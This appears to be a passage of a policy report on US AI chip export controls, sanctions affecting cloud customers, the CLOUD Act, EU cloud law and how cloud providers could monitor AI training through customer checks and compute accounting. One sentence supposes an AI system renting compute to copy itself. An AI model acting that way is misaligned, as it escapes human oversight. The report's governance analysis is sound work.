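Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a sale to Malaysia may never involve a shipment from the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers these chips by extending US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The Diffusion Rule's version applied to advanced chips "destined to any location worldwide", according to the text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. The November rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept this worldwide scope.

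For many goods, American controls stop applying if American parts make up only a small share of a foreign product's value. Morrison Foerster notes that the new requirement has no such allowance. A European company cannot avoid it by building an Nvidia chip into a server that is otherwise European.

The Bureau can punish a Malaysian provider even if it has no American office or bank account. It can put the provider on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, and refuse the licences. This would hurt the provider because AI chips become outdated within a few years and it will need to buy more. The provider's suppliers also have to obey the rule, and many of them have assets in the United States.

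The chip rule covers any data centre that uses controlled chips, which greatly extends American reach. Richardson and colleagues estimate that a rule covering only American cloud companies would leave out about half of data centre investment outside the United States. The chip rule depends much more on American companies' dominance in AI chips than on the dominance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud services.

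The rule is still easier to enforce when there are few cloud providers. The Bureau can ask three hyperscalers about all their large Chinese customers, but to get the same information from neoclouds, it would have to find and monitor dozens of them. The rule places legal duties on small foreign providers but doesn't give the Bureau more staff to check that they comply.

A Chinese customer could avoid US controls by renting Huawei's AI chips, although Huawei has few to supply outside China. These chips may also be subject to US controls. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that some of Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been produced in violation of US export rules, and that companies using them risked breaking those rules too.

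The November rule seems to leave out data centres in the United States. Its requirements apply to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, so they don't cover a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 10,000 chips there without an export licence, but the provider would need one for the same chips in Malaysia. The computing is equally useful to the customer in either place, but American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily, which may partly explain the difference.

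### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The Bureau says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning someone might secretly send the chips on to a banned buyer. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

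Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule would bring much more scrutiny to chip sales to third-party data centres abroad. The article's online summary wrongly places these data centres "in arms-embargoed nations", an important mistake for foreign customers. The rule concerns data centres that serve companies from those nations, whatever country the data centres are in, and the five countries that now need licences are all American trading partners.

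Chips going to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need one of these licences if the seller files the required reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security has published filing instructions, which it warns may change. The exclusion removes only the country-based licence requirement. An American company in Malaysia, for example, still needs a licence to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer.

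Some business arrangements will be hard to classify. Microsoft, for instance, rents capacity from neoclouds. If a Malaysian company bought chips and rented all of them to Microsoft, the buyer would be Malaysian but the user would be American. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as applying to qualifying "ultimate consignees or end users", so whether it covers these chips may depend on which company the Bureau regards as the end user. If it is Microsoft, local companies could keep building data centres as suppliers to the hyperscalers, but would find it harder to compete with the hyperscalers themselves.

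### Whether the rule favours the hyperscalers

In the five countries, the exclusion favours American companies of any size, so CoreWeave can use it as well as Amazon can. OVHcloud, which already has a data centre in Singapore, cannot use it and needs a licence to add advanced chips there, even though the company is from France, a close American ally. An American competitor in Singapore needs only to make sure that its supplier files a report.

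Waiting for a licence may cost a local provider more than the paperwork does. A provider that planned to install 1,000 chips and rent them out at $3.00 an hour each would lose $72,000 in revenue for every day it waited, or about $6.5 million over 90 days, if it could have rented all of them immediately. It might also have to pay for an empty building, and its bank might not lend until it had the licence. A large customer that needs capacity by a fixed date would have good reason to choose an American provider.

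The earlier pricing model shows how this could affect customers. Suppose that three of the five equal providers are American and exempt from licensing, which adds 12 cents an hour to the costs of the two local ones. The price rises from $3.00 to $3.04. Each American provider's profit rises by 8%, and each local provider's falls by 15%. These numbers are also invented. A long delay would affect competition more than this steady increase in costs.

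The 2024 customer checks would have burdened American companies, but the November rule puts the extra burden on their foreign rivals, so customers in the five countries have less to gain from leaving American providers.

Alibaba already needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips. The new licences also put local and European providers at a disadvantage there. This changes little for a customer that wants ordinary servers, because the controls cover only advanced chips. The Jakarta company, which needs AI chips, may find that nearly all the newly available capacity nearby is American.

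Hyperscalers could lose business too because, like local providers, they must either give up large Chinese AI customers or get a licence to serve them. Chinese demand was one reason to build in South-East Asia. If Chinese customers cannot rent as much, some existing chips will become available to others, which could lower prices for a while. The hyperscalers' advantage is also limited to some regions, since a provider in France or Germany does not need a licence to install chips at home, provided that its customers do not trigger the rule.

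The new system restricts hyperscalers less than the Diffusion Rule did, because American companies no longer have to keep half their capacity at home or limit each middle-tier country to 7% of it. Local providers in countries such as India and Poland also gained, because the national allowance that limited them was removed and no licence requirement replaced it. Local providers in the five named countries have the strongest case that the rule treats them unfairly, and the harm to them will depend on how quickly the Bureau processes their applications.

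### How the rule was received

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This may cause practical problems because companies rely on BIS staff to explain unclear terms such as "linked data centers", which the staff did not draft.

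Lawyers expect industry to focus on the threshold and on how to add up chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on both, and that parts of the rule were unexpected and will have major implications for many industries. Providers would benefit from a higher threshold and a narrow definition of linked data centres, since either would let them keep more Chinese customers. Clearer rules would also spare customers from other countries unnecessary questions.

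The United States is putting pressure on foreign governments as well as their companies. The Bureau says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. These measures could hurt businesses unrelated to computing. For example, a Malaysian furniture exporter might face an American import restriction because a data centre in the country had rented chips to a prohibited customer.

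Such pressure gives governments a reason to police chips themselves. Malaysia had already begun requiring permits in July 2025 to export or tranship high-performance US-origin AI chips. The permits help to stop smuggling, but they do not prevent a Chinese company from remotely using chips that stay in Malaysia. To satisfy the US government now, Malaysia might have to collect information about who rents chips in its data centres, in order to enforce another country's rule.

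### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would address renting more directly. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the current regulations, to let the Commerce Department control foreign persons' use of listed items over a network, as well as the items' movement.

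The bill would give the Department a new power to require licences, but would not itself ban anything. The Department would still have to decide which customers needed a licence and how much computing they could rent without one. It could copy the November rule's threshold, set a much lower one or leave the power unused.

| | November 2026 rule | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Sending chips abroad, or changing their use there | Using controlled items over a network |
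| Data centres in the United States | Apparently outside the licence requirement | Department could include them |
| Threshold | 12,000,000 TPP | Department would decide |
| Status | In force since November 19, 2026 | Passed by the House in January 2026 |

The bill would give the Department a firmer legal basis for regulating remote access. The Department now has to argue that a data centre "transfers" a chip by renting it to a new kind of customer, even though the chip stays in the same room with the same owner. A provider could dispute that, though it might not win because courts have limited power to review export controls. If the law explicitly covered remote access, the provider would not have that argument.

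Explicit authority would also let a future administration set much stricter rules, such as requiring a licence for remote access to even a single chip or for every customer in a country, including those using data centres in Virginia. The November rule already covers foreign clouds through their chips, so the bill would mainly extend controls to American data centres and provide greater legal certainty. The effect on most foreign customers would depend on how the Department used its new power.

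The bill has a companion in the Senate, but there is no clear sign that the Senate had passed either version by early December 2026. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, which lapsed when that Congress ended. The bill will lapse again unless the Senate acts before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The November rule makes the bill less urgent, though the Department could withdraw that rule as easily as it abandoned the last one.

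## What has happened to foreign customers

The November 2026 chip rule is only weeks old and the customer checks proposed in 2024 never took effect, so nobody has measured how foreign customers respond to either. The best measurements of how cloud customers react to regulation concern a European privacy law. For American rules, the evidence comes mostly from a few disputes in which a customer lost a service or had reason to fear losing it.

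### Cloud use after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires organisations to protect the personal data they hold, keep records of how they use it, and correct or delete it when people ask. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used the records of a large, unnamed cloud provider to see how companies reacted. The records show how much data each customer stored each month, how much processing it used and what it paid. They compared about 16,300 companies that used only European data centres with about 16,400 that used only American ones. One of the four researchers works at Microsoft.

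The team used the American companies' growth to estimate how much the European ones would have grown without the law. Suppose storage grew by 50% among American companies and by 20% among similar European ones. The Europeans would be storing 20% less than expected (1.20 ÷ 1.50 = 0.80), even if they had deleted nothing. This method would mislead if the two groups had already been growing at different rates, but the team found no sign of that in the two years before the law.

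In the law's second year, European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than the comparison predicted. The first-year falls were about half as large. The team took these percentages directly from logarithmic estimates. Converted exactly, the second-year falls are about 23% and 14%.

Some companies might have moved their data to another provider or to their own machines, which these records would not show. But the results were similar for companies that used only this provider, and for start-ups, which seldom have their own servers. European companies were also less likely than American ones to leave the cloud after the law took effect, and most apparently stayed but used it less.

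To estimate what the law cost these companies, the team modelled how they combine data with processing, and found that it was hard to substitute one for the other. If data became 10% more expensive relative to processing, a typical company would reduce its ratio of data to processing by only 3% to 4%. From the changes in each company's use, the team inferred that the law had raised the cost of data by an average of 22%, which can be thought of as covering security, record keeping and the risk of fines.

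Data made up 23% of what companies spent on data and processing together. A 22% increase in the cost of data would therefore add about 5% to the combined bill if nobody changed their behaviour, and the full model gives 3.9%. Because computing is a small part of most companies' costs, total production costs rose by 0.6% for software companies, 0.2% for other services and 0.1% for manufacturers. This came to €18.1 billion a year across the EU companies in those industries. The estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer, and any benefit to the people whose data the law protects.

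### What the privacy study says about foreign rules

The GDPR places duties on the customer, whichever cloud it uses, so a European company could not avoid them by moving from an American provider to a French one. The American identity checks would have applied to the provider, so a customer could have avoided them by moving to a non-American one. The study therefore cannot show how many customers would change provider to avoid a foreign rule.

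The study also left out companies that used data centres on both continents, to keep the comparison clean. This probably excluded American retailers with European customers. Those retailers had to obey another government's law, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that sell to people in the EU.

The study found that the provider's storage prices did not rise in Europe relative to the United States, so it had either absorbed its own compliance costs or spread them across customers everywhere. The study cannot show which. If the provider spread them, Americans helped to pay for a European rule, much as foreigners might have helped to pay for American identity checks.

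The cost of data also rose less for larger companies. This fits the earlier argument that compliance burdens small firms most, although the firms here are customers rather than providers.

Few other studies measure how cloud users respond to regulation. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhuo and others, which found no short-term effect of the GDPR on internet infrastructure links between countries subject to it and other countries. Customers can reduce the data they store within months, but the networks they use change more slowly.

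### An Indian refinery loses its software

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian company with about 8% of the country's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. Microsoft did so because the EU had imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18. The Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of Nayara.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining of Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and saying it had lost access to its own data and to Microsoft's products (WorldECR, *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension*, 2025). The court gave Microsoft formal notice of the case on July 28. Two days later, before the hearing, Microsoft restored the services. Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reported that Microsoft said it was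 "committed to supporting all its customers" and was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

Microsoft suspended Nayara's services and then restored them. It is uncertain whether European law required the suspension, because Nayara was still under the same sanctions when Microsoft reversed its decision. WorldECR reported Nayara's claim that the court had disposed of the case in its favour and allowed it to return if the problem recurred. But Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the company withdrew its petition. The case therefore set no precedent on whether a provider may cut off an Indian customer because of a foreign government's sanctions.

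Nayara's refinery was running at reduced capacity at the time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The sanctions did more visible damage by disrupting shipping than by interrupting Microsoft's services.

Nayara had an important advantage because its contract dispute was with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which an Indian court could summon. Subsidiaries help foreign rules reach customers in other countries, but those customers can also sue the subsidiaries in their own courts.

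Providers can also withdraw from a whole country. In March 2022, Microsoft suspended all new sales in Russia, including sales to businesses that were not on any government's sanctions list (Microsoft, 2023).

### The prosecutor's email account

President Trump signed an order on February 6, 2025, allowing sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, and the United States sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Americans who provide services to someone under these sanctions risk up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

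Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court, heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported. His denial concerned the court as a whole. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that one official had been disconnected, saying it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official".

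British members of parliament pressed Microsoft on this in February 2026 (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Hugh Milward, a vice-president at the company, told them that the court had made the decision and could switch its own users' accounts on and off. One member, Martin Wrigley, objected that Khan had no reason to stop using the account himself and that Microsoft had had to follow the sanctions. Milward replied "We did", then repeated that the court controlled its users.

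Microsoft's statements confirm that Khan lost his account because of the sanctions and that the company was involved. Microsoft also says that the rest of the court kept its service, and nothing contradicts this. The court has not publicly confirmed who decided to close the account. This matters little to a customer assessing the risk, because the court would have had no reason to close it without the American order.

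Milward also said Microsoft would not have a business for long if it "started willingly cutting off our customers". This is a good reason to expect Microsoft to resist, but a provider facing criminal penalties is not acting willingly. Charlie Maynard, another member, made the same point, saying the US government has a much bigger stick to use on Microsoft than anyone else.

### Sanctions on the whole court

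The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself on October 9, 2026, having already sanctioned 17 people under the order, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on Mr. Sanctions, a blog that reproduces Treasury notices. Quell (2026) reported in *'Piece by piece'* that American businesses had six months, until April 2027, to end their ties with the court. In *US sanctions against the ICC*, Anderson (2026) describes this as an ultimatum to the court and its supporters.

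The Treasury made an exception for software on the same day. According to Mr. Sanctions, General License 14 authorises "certain transactions" with the court that involve telecommunications and enterprise software. The Russian state agency Sputnik, citing a Dutch newspaper, reported that American companies could keep supplying, developing and maintaining such software, and that the licence had no end date (Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026)). Neither description mentions rented servers, so it is unclear how far the exception covers infrastructure.

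The court has kept much of its American technology during the most severe sanctions it has faced, but only under a licence from the US government, which imposed them. The Treasury can normally amend or revoke such a licence at any time. Two weeks before the sanctions, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the court. Neither Microsoft nor the court is known to have confirmed this, and the later licence would make such a break harder to explain.

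The Dutch company ProcoliX, which sells cloud services and secure email, did give up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions, according to the Russian trade site CNews. A European company may depend on American banks, software or customers, and the court's business may be worth much less to it than those. Spier and Van Loo's model predicts that a supplier will drop a customer when the penalty is large compared with the revenue from that customer. Moving to a European provider would therefore not have fully protected the court.

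The court had known for more than a year that it might have to leave. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the site Justice Info, reports that the court depended heavily on American cloud services. In 2022 it signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with the American company Relativity, whose cloud software the prosecutor's office uses to store and analyse evidence. The office also uses eVault, a cloud service from a Boston company, to manage all the electronic evidence it collects. After the first sanctions, staff made backup copies in case Microsoft withdrew, and the office's work slowed while people tried to work out what they were still allowed to do.

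On October 31, 2025, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, a set of open-source programs from a German public company. It was still working with Microsoft in 2026, and outsiders could not tell how much of the switch was complete. Replacing Office also does not move the court's evidence systems.

### Why a European data centre is not enough

The CLOUD Act concerns access to data, unlike sanctions, which can end a service. The US Congress passed it in March 2018 to settle a dispute that began when American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not extend to Ireland, and an appeals court agreed. The case was before the Supreme Court when the new law made it moot.

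The Act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Suppose a Dutch hospital keeps patient records with Amazon in Frankfurt. An American prosecutor who wants the contents of those records normally needs a warrant from a US judge, based on probable cause that the records contain evidence of a crime. The prosecutor serves the warrant on Amazon in the United States, and Amazon must produce the records if it can obtain them.

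Having a German subsidiary own the building may not help if the American parent still controls the data. Control depends on facts such as whether the parent's engineers can retrieve the files or the parent can order the subsidiary to retrieve them. If either is possible, the location of the disk makes little difference.

A provider that obeys an American order might break European law. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order does not in itself justify transferring personal data unless an international agreement supports it. The CLOUD Act lets providers challenge some orders that conflict with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has signed an agreement with the United States, which Britain and Australia have done but the EU has not. A provider could still ask an American judge to take European law into account under older legal principles, but might not succeed.

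In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. Amazon says that since 2020, when it began publishing the number of such disclosures, it has not given the US government any content that businesses or governments stored outside the United States. On this evidence, American warrants have rarely, if ever, exposed these customers' data. A hospital might reasonably accept the risk of disclosure, but a defence ministry might not.

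If the hospital encrypts its records and keeps the key itself, Amazon can hand over only unreadable files. This works well for backups, but ordinary software has to decrypt data to use it, and the customer then depends on the provider's safeguards.

Canada, like the United States, has sought data held abroad. In 2024, Canadian police obtained an order for customer data that the French provider OVHcloud held outside Canada, because the company has a Canadian subsidiary. A customer that chooses a European provider with American operations may face similar questions about US jurisdiction.

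### What the American companies offer instead

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have responded with sovereign clouds, which are services designed to limit foreign legal or operational control. These services differ in who runs the machines, and that matters more than whether a service is called sovereign.

| Service | Who runs it | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's German companies, with staff in the EU | American parent company |
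| Azure Local | The customer, on its own premises | Microsoft's software and updates |
| S3NS | A company controlled by the French firm Thales | Google's software and updates |

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026 and plans to invest €7.8 billion there. It is separate from Amazon's other data centres, and Amazon designed it to keep running if its connection to the rest of the company failed. This protects customers well against a technical cut-off but less well against a warrant, because an American court could still find that the parent company controls its subsidiary.

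Azure Local is stronger in that respect because the data can stay on the customer's own machines. Milward told the British committee that it could run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload". Those limits matter because a system that receives no security updates becomes steadily more dangerous to use. Microsoft has also set up a separate governance structure in the EU and promised in contracts to defend government customers in American courts, but that promise is useful only if the service continues during the case.

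Some French customers get Google's software through Thales's company S3NS. In December 2025 S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, a French security certificate that limits how large a stake non-EU companies may hold in a provider. An American prosecutor would find it hard to show that Google controls the data S3NS holds. But if the US government prohibited Google from supporting S3NS, the service would eventually have the same trouble with updates as Azure Local.

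None of these arrangements takes American AI chips outside US export controls.

### The EU's proposed cloud law

European governments could give local providers more business by changing what public bodies buy. The European Commission proposed this on June 3, 2026, in its Cloud and AI Development Act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the Commission wants to address the EU's lack of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers. The proposal was still before the EU's legislators in mid-November.

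The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels", with stricter requirements for security and independence at each level. Level 1 allows providers with owners from outside the EU, according to Euronews' *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (2026). Public bodies would have to assess the risks of each activity. For work that affects public order, such as law enforcement or national security, they could buy only services at level 2 or above, according to Malta Business Bureau's *CADA Brief* (2026). The most sensitive work, such as some defence processing, could require level 4.

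American companies can probably meet the proposed EU standards for most of the market, although Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claims that the CLOUD Act prevents any of them from doing so legally. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects the hyperscalers' ordinary services to satisfy the first two levels, and thinks ring-fenced versions might satisfy the third. Only the fourth might require a provider to be beyond the reach of foreign law, depending on the final wording. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* also notes that the proposal does not exclude non-EU providers as such.

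If Pinsent Masons is right, a police force that had to buy at level 2 could keep using an American cloud. The digital rights group Open Future similarly concluded in November that the rules were "likely to preserve the status quo" (Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026)). It criticised the Commission for presenting dependence as a question of sovereignty but addressing it through information security rules. A cloud can be secure against hackers and still stop working because of an order from Washington.

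Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, presents the opposite criticism, made by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include American cloud companies. The complaint is more plausible for level 4 and for the proposed requirement that public buyers consider "Union added value" as well as price. A local provider could then win a contract with a higher bid, though how much higher would depend on the weight each buyer gave the criterion.

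The effects could later spread beyond government. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) reports that the Commission could require companies in certain essential sectors to carry out similar risk assessments. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies buy far more computing than police forces do, so this power might eventually matter more than the four levels. Some members of the European Parliament want to go further in reducing dependence on foreign providers (Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026)). The European trade publication Techzine headlined its article on the original text *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious but spare the US*.

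### Who has actually moved

Many more customers talk about leaving the American providers than leave. In a Gartner survey of 241 technology executives in Western Europe, published in November 2025, 61% expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local or regional cloud providers. Those respondents need not be planning to leave, since a company could rely more on a local provider by giving it one new project while doubling its spending with Amazon.

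Synergy estimates that European providers had about 15% of their home market in 2022 and still had about 15% in July 2025. The later estimate came only two months after the news about Khan's email, so it doesn't rule out a later change. Worldwide, the three leaders have since lost a little share, but the newcomers in Synergy's rankings are American AI companies, not European hosts.

Some public bodies have replaced American products, mostly office software and email. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's system to open-source programs by October 2025. It expected to spend €9 million on the change in 2026 and to save over €15 million in licence fees that year, so the savings would cover the budgeted cost in about seven months. That estimate leaves out the time staff lose learning the new programs. Austria's armed forces have also replaced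 Microsoft Office on about 16,000 computers.

These cases are weak evidence about cloud infrastructure. A word processor does the same job in every office, and free replacements have existed for decades. Moving an application between clouds is much harder, and fewer than 1% of the customers in the CMA's inquiry changed provider in a year. Schleswig-Holstein saved money because it stopped paying for licences, whereas a customer that changes cloud provider still has to rent servers.

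Foreign customers appear to be leaving at different speeds. Governments have begun to replace office software within a year or two of deciding to leave. Organisations with large stores of records, like the ICC, need longer and may have to keep paying for the old system while they build the new one. Most private companies have stayed, though not necessarily because they are unable to leave. A retailer that thinks Washington is very unlikely ever to cut it off may sensibly decide not to pay to switch as a precaution.

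Customers that need large numbers of AI chips are the closest to being captive. They often bring their own software, so they can change providers more easily than a hospital can, but nearly all the alternatives use American chips.

### Customers in poorer countries

A German ministry can choose among dozens of European hosts and can pay for a trial. A hospital in Nairobi has fewer local providers to choose from, and perhaps none as reliable as an American company. The choice is even narrower for AI work, since the Oxford team found AI chips for rent from the large providers in only 33 countries.

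The new sovereign services do little for these customers. Amazon built its version for a market large enough to recoup an investment of billions of euros, and Azure Local requires customers to buy and run their own machines. A small country also has less bargaining power. The Dutch government has talked directly to the ICC's suppliers to discourage them from going further than the sanctions required, and it could do so because the Netherlands is a rich country where those companies have large businesses.

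Chinese providers are often the most realistic alternative. Huawei has cloud data centres in South Africa and Egypt, and Alibaba is strong in South-East Asia. A customer that moves to them is exposed to Chinese law instead of American law, and both make companies hand over data stored abroad. Splitting work between American and Chinese providers might be safer than choosing one, but a small company can seldom afford two systems.

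Exchange rates can matter much more to these customers than the cost of regulation. American providers generally set their prices in dollars. A Nigerian company with a $1,000 monthly bill paid about 460,000 naira in early June 2023, before the government let the currency fall, and around 1.5 million naira a year later. Identity checks would have added roughly a dollar to the same bill, based on the Commerce Department's high estimate of their cost, about 0.1% of revenue.

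Local providers can attract customers worried about currency risk by charging in naira. But these providers buy servers in dollars and pay for generators when the electricity fails. Okra, a Nigerian company that launched a cloud service with naira prices to compete with the American providers, closed in 2025. Its failure does not prove that others will fail, but it shows why a customer might hesitate to move its records to a local start-up.

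In October 2019 the American software company Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela, because it interpreted a US order against the Venezuelan government as prohibiting almost all business with the country. Customers had three weeks to download their files. Adobe reversed the decision on the day of the deadline, after the US government granted it a licence.

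## What cloud providers can observe and enforce

To apply its Venezuelan ban, Adobe needed to know only which country a customer was in. Cloud companies would need to know much more to help a government oversee AI, including who is renting the chips, how much computing the customer has done and whether the customer is training a model.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and seven co-authors, is the fullest early account of how cloud providers could help regulate AI. It proposes that providers protect AI models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers say about themselves and their work, and enforce rules by limiting or cutting off access. Often the government would see the records only if it suspected a violation or was investigating an accident.

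Egan and Heim had proposed customer checks in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They preferred checks to a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies because they thought a ban would take business from American providers and push China to build its own capacity. They also pointed out that a provider can end a rental at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. A footnote adds that if every customer has to be a real person or company, an AI system can't rent computers on its own account to make copies of itself.

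The Biden administration took up part of the idea in Executive Order 14110, but President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department finished its rule. The November 2026 chip rule revived a narrower version. Its limit depends on how many chips a customer can use, so a provider can usually apply it without knowing what the customer is doing with them.

### What providers already know

The table is based on the 2024 paper's review of providers' privacy policies and its conversations with the companies.

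| Information | What it helps to establish | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of machines, hours used | Amount of compute | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic in the data centre | Amount of compute, type of work | Yes | Partly, with a loss of speed |
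| Activity of individual chips | Amount of compute, type of work | Some do | Partly, with a loss of speed |
| The customer's code and data | Which model it is training, and on what | No | – |

Cloud providers are most reliable when they measure quantities, because a customer can't easily rent 4,000 chips and be billed for only 400.

### Verifying identity and ownership

A provider may already hold a customer's telephone number, tax number, bank details and sometimes a copy of an identity document. These are usually enough to collect payment, but they don't prove who controls the company. The November 2026 rule concerns direct and indirect owners, and a payment card doesn't identify the shareholders of a foreign parent company. Owners can also change after the account opens.

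Heim and colleagues propose enhanced due diligence, a method from banking in which the provider might commission an intelligence report on a customer and the people behind it. This would be excessive for someone renting a $5 server but reasonable for a customer spending tens of millions of dollars. They would also check American customers, whom the 2024 draft would have checked only to confirm that they were American. Even thorough checks may become less reliable. Their 2024 paper already cited websites that claimed to produce convincing fake identity documents with AI.

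European privacy law places fewer limits on information about companies than on information about people, so a scheme for large AI developers would raise fewer privacy problems than one for every account. It would still involve some personal data, such as the names of owners and directors. A provider that collected those names for billing would need a legal basis for using them to enforce AI rules. European courts have also struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

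Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the government of the customer's country, if that country is an ally with a suitable agreement. A German developer's details would go to the German government, and the US government would receive only what Germany had agreed to share. The Jakarta company would benefit only if Indonesia obtained such an agreement.

### Adding up compute

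"Compute accounting" is the paper's term for estimating how many operations a customer's chips have performed. The calculation is:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a customer rents 4,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and the customer achieves 40% of that:

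4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The customer would exceed that threshold if it used all this computing to train one model. At $3.00 per chip-hour, it would owe the provider about $26 million.

The provider knows the number of chips and the time from its invoice, and the peak speed from the manufacturer. It has to estimate or measure utilisation, which here determines whether the customer crosses the threshold. At 25% utilisation the customer would perform 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the threshold, but would cross it at about 32%. Counters built into the chips and measurements of power use and data moving between machines can give a better figure for utilisation. If the customer trained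 with 8-bit numbers, the peak speed would double.

Even an exact total is only an upper limit on the computation used for any one model, because the customer might have trained several smaller models or spent half the time running a finished one. But an upper limit is often enough to show that a customer stayed below a regulatory threshold. The Jakarta company's 64 chips could perform at most 2.3 × 10²³ operations in six weeks, about 2% of the European threshold, so its provider could rule it out from the invoice alone.

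In the 2024 paper's example, reaching 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in order 14110, would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But at the speed used above, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and 38,000 would be enough to reach the threshold. A provider that watched only customers with at least 60,000 chips would therefore miss some that it was supposed to report.

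Providers would need to collect little new data for compute accounting. They would have to keep a running total of each customer's compute use, perhaps over several years and many accounts, and say in their terms of service how they use the measurements.

### Telling training from other work

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. When a company runs a finished model for the public, the load rises and falls with the number of requests. Training also takes more energy for the same amount of text, because after each pass through the model the chips work out how to correct it, which takes about twice as much computation as the pass itself.

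Workload classification uses such differences to infer what a customer is doing. In the procedure that Heim and colleagues outline, a provider lists which of its machine set-ups are large enough to train an advanced model. It then records known kinds of work running on them and uses the recordings to write rules or train a classifier. Customers who rent one of these set-ups declare what they plan to do, software compares the declaration with the readings, and staff follow up doubtful cases.

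Six companies said in interviews that providers already take many of the readings to find faults and improve their service. The recordings of known work, the declarations and the follow-up would be new.

None of this requires a provider to inspect a customer's code or data, but the readings can still expose sensitive information. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites earlier research in which physical signals revealed a model's design, its contents and even text that users had typed. A provider that stored very detailed readings would need to guard them almost as carefully as the models.

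### What tests in 2026 found

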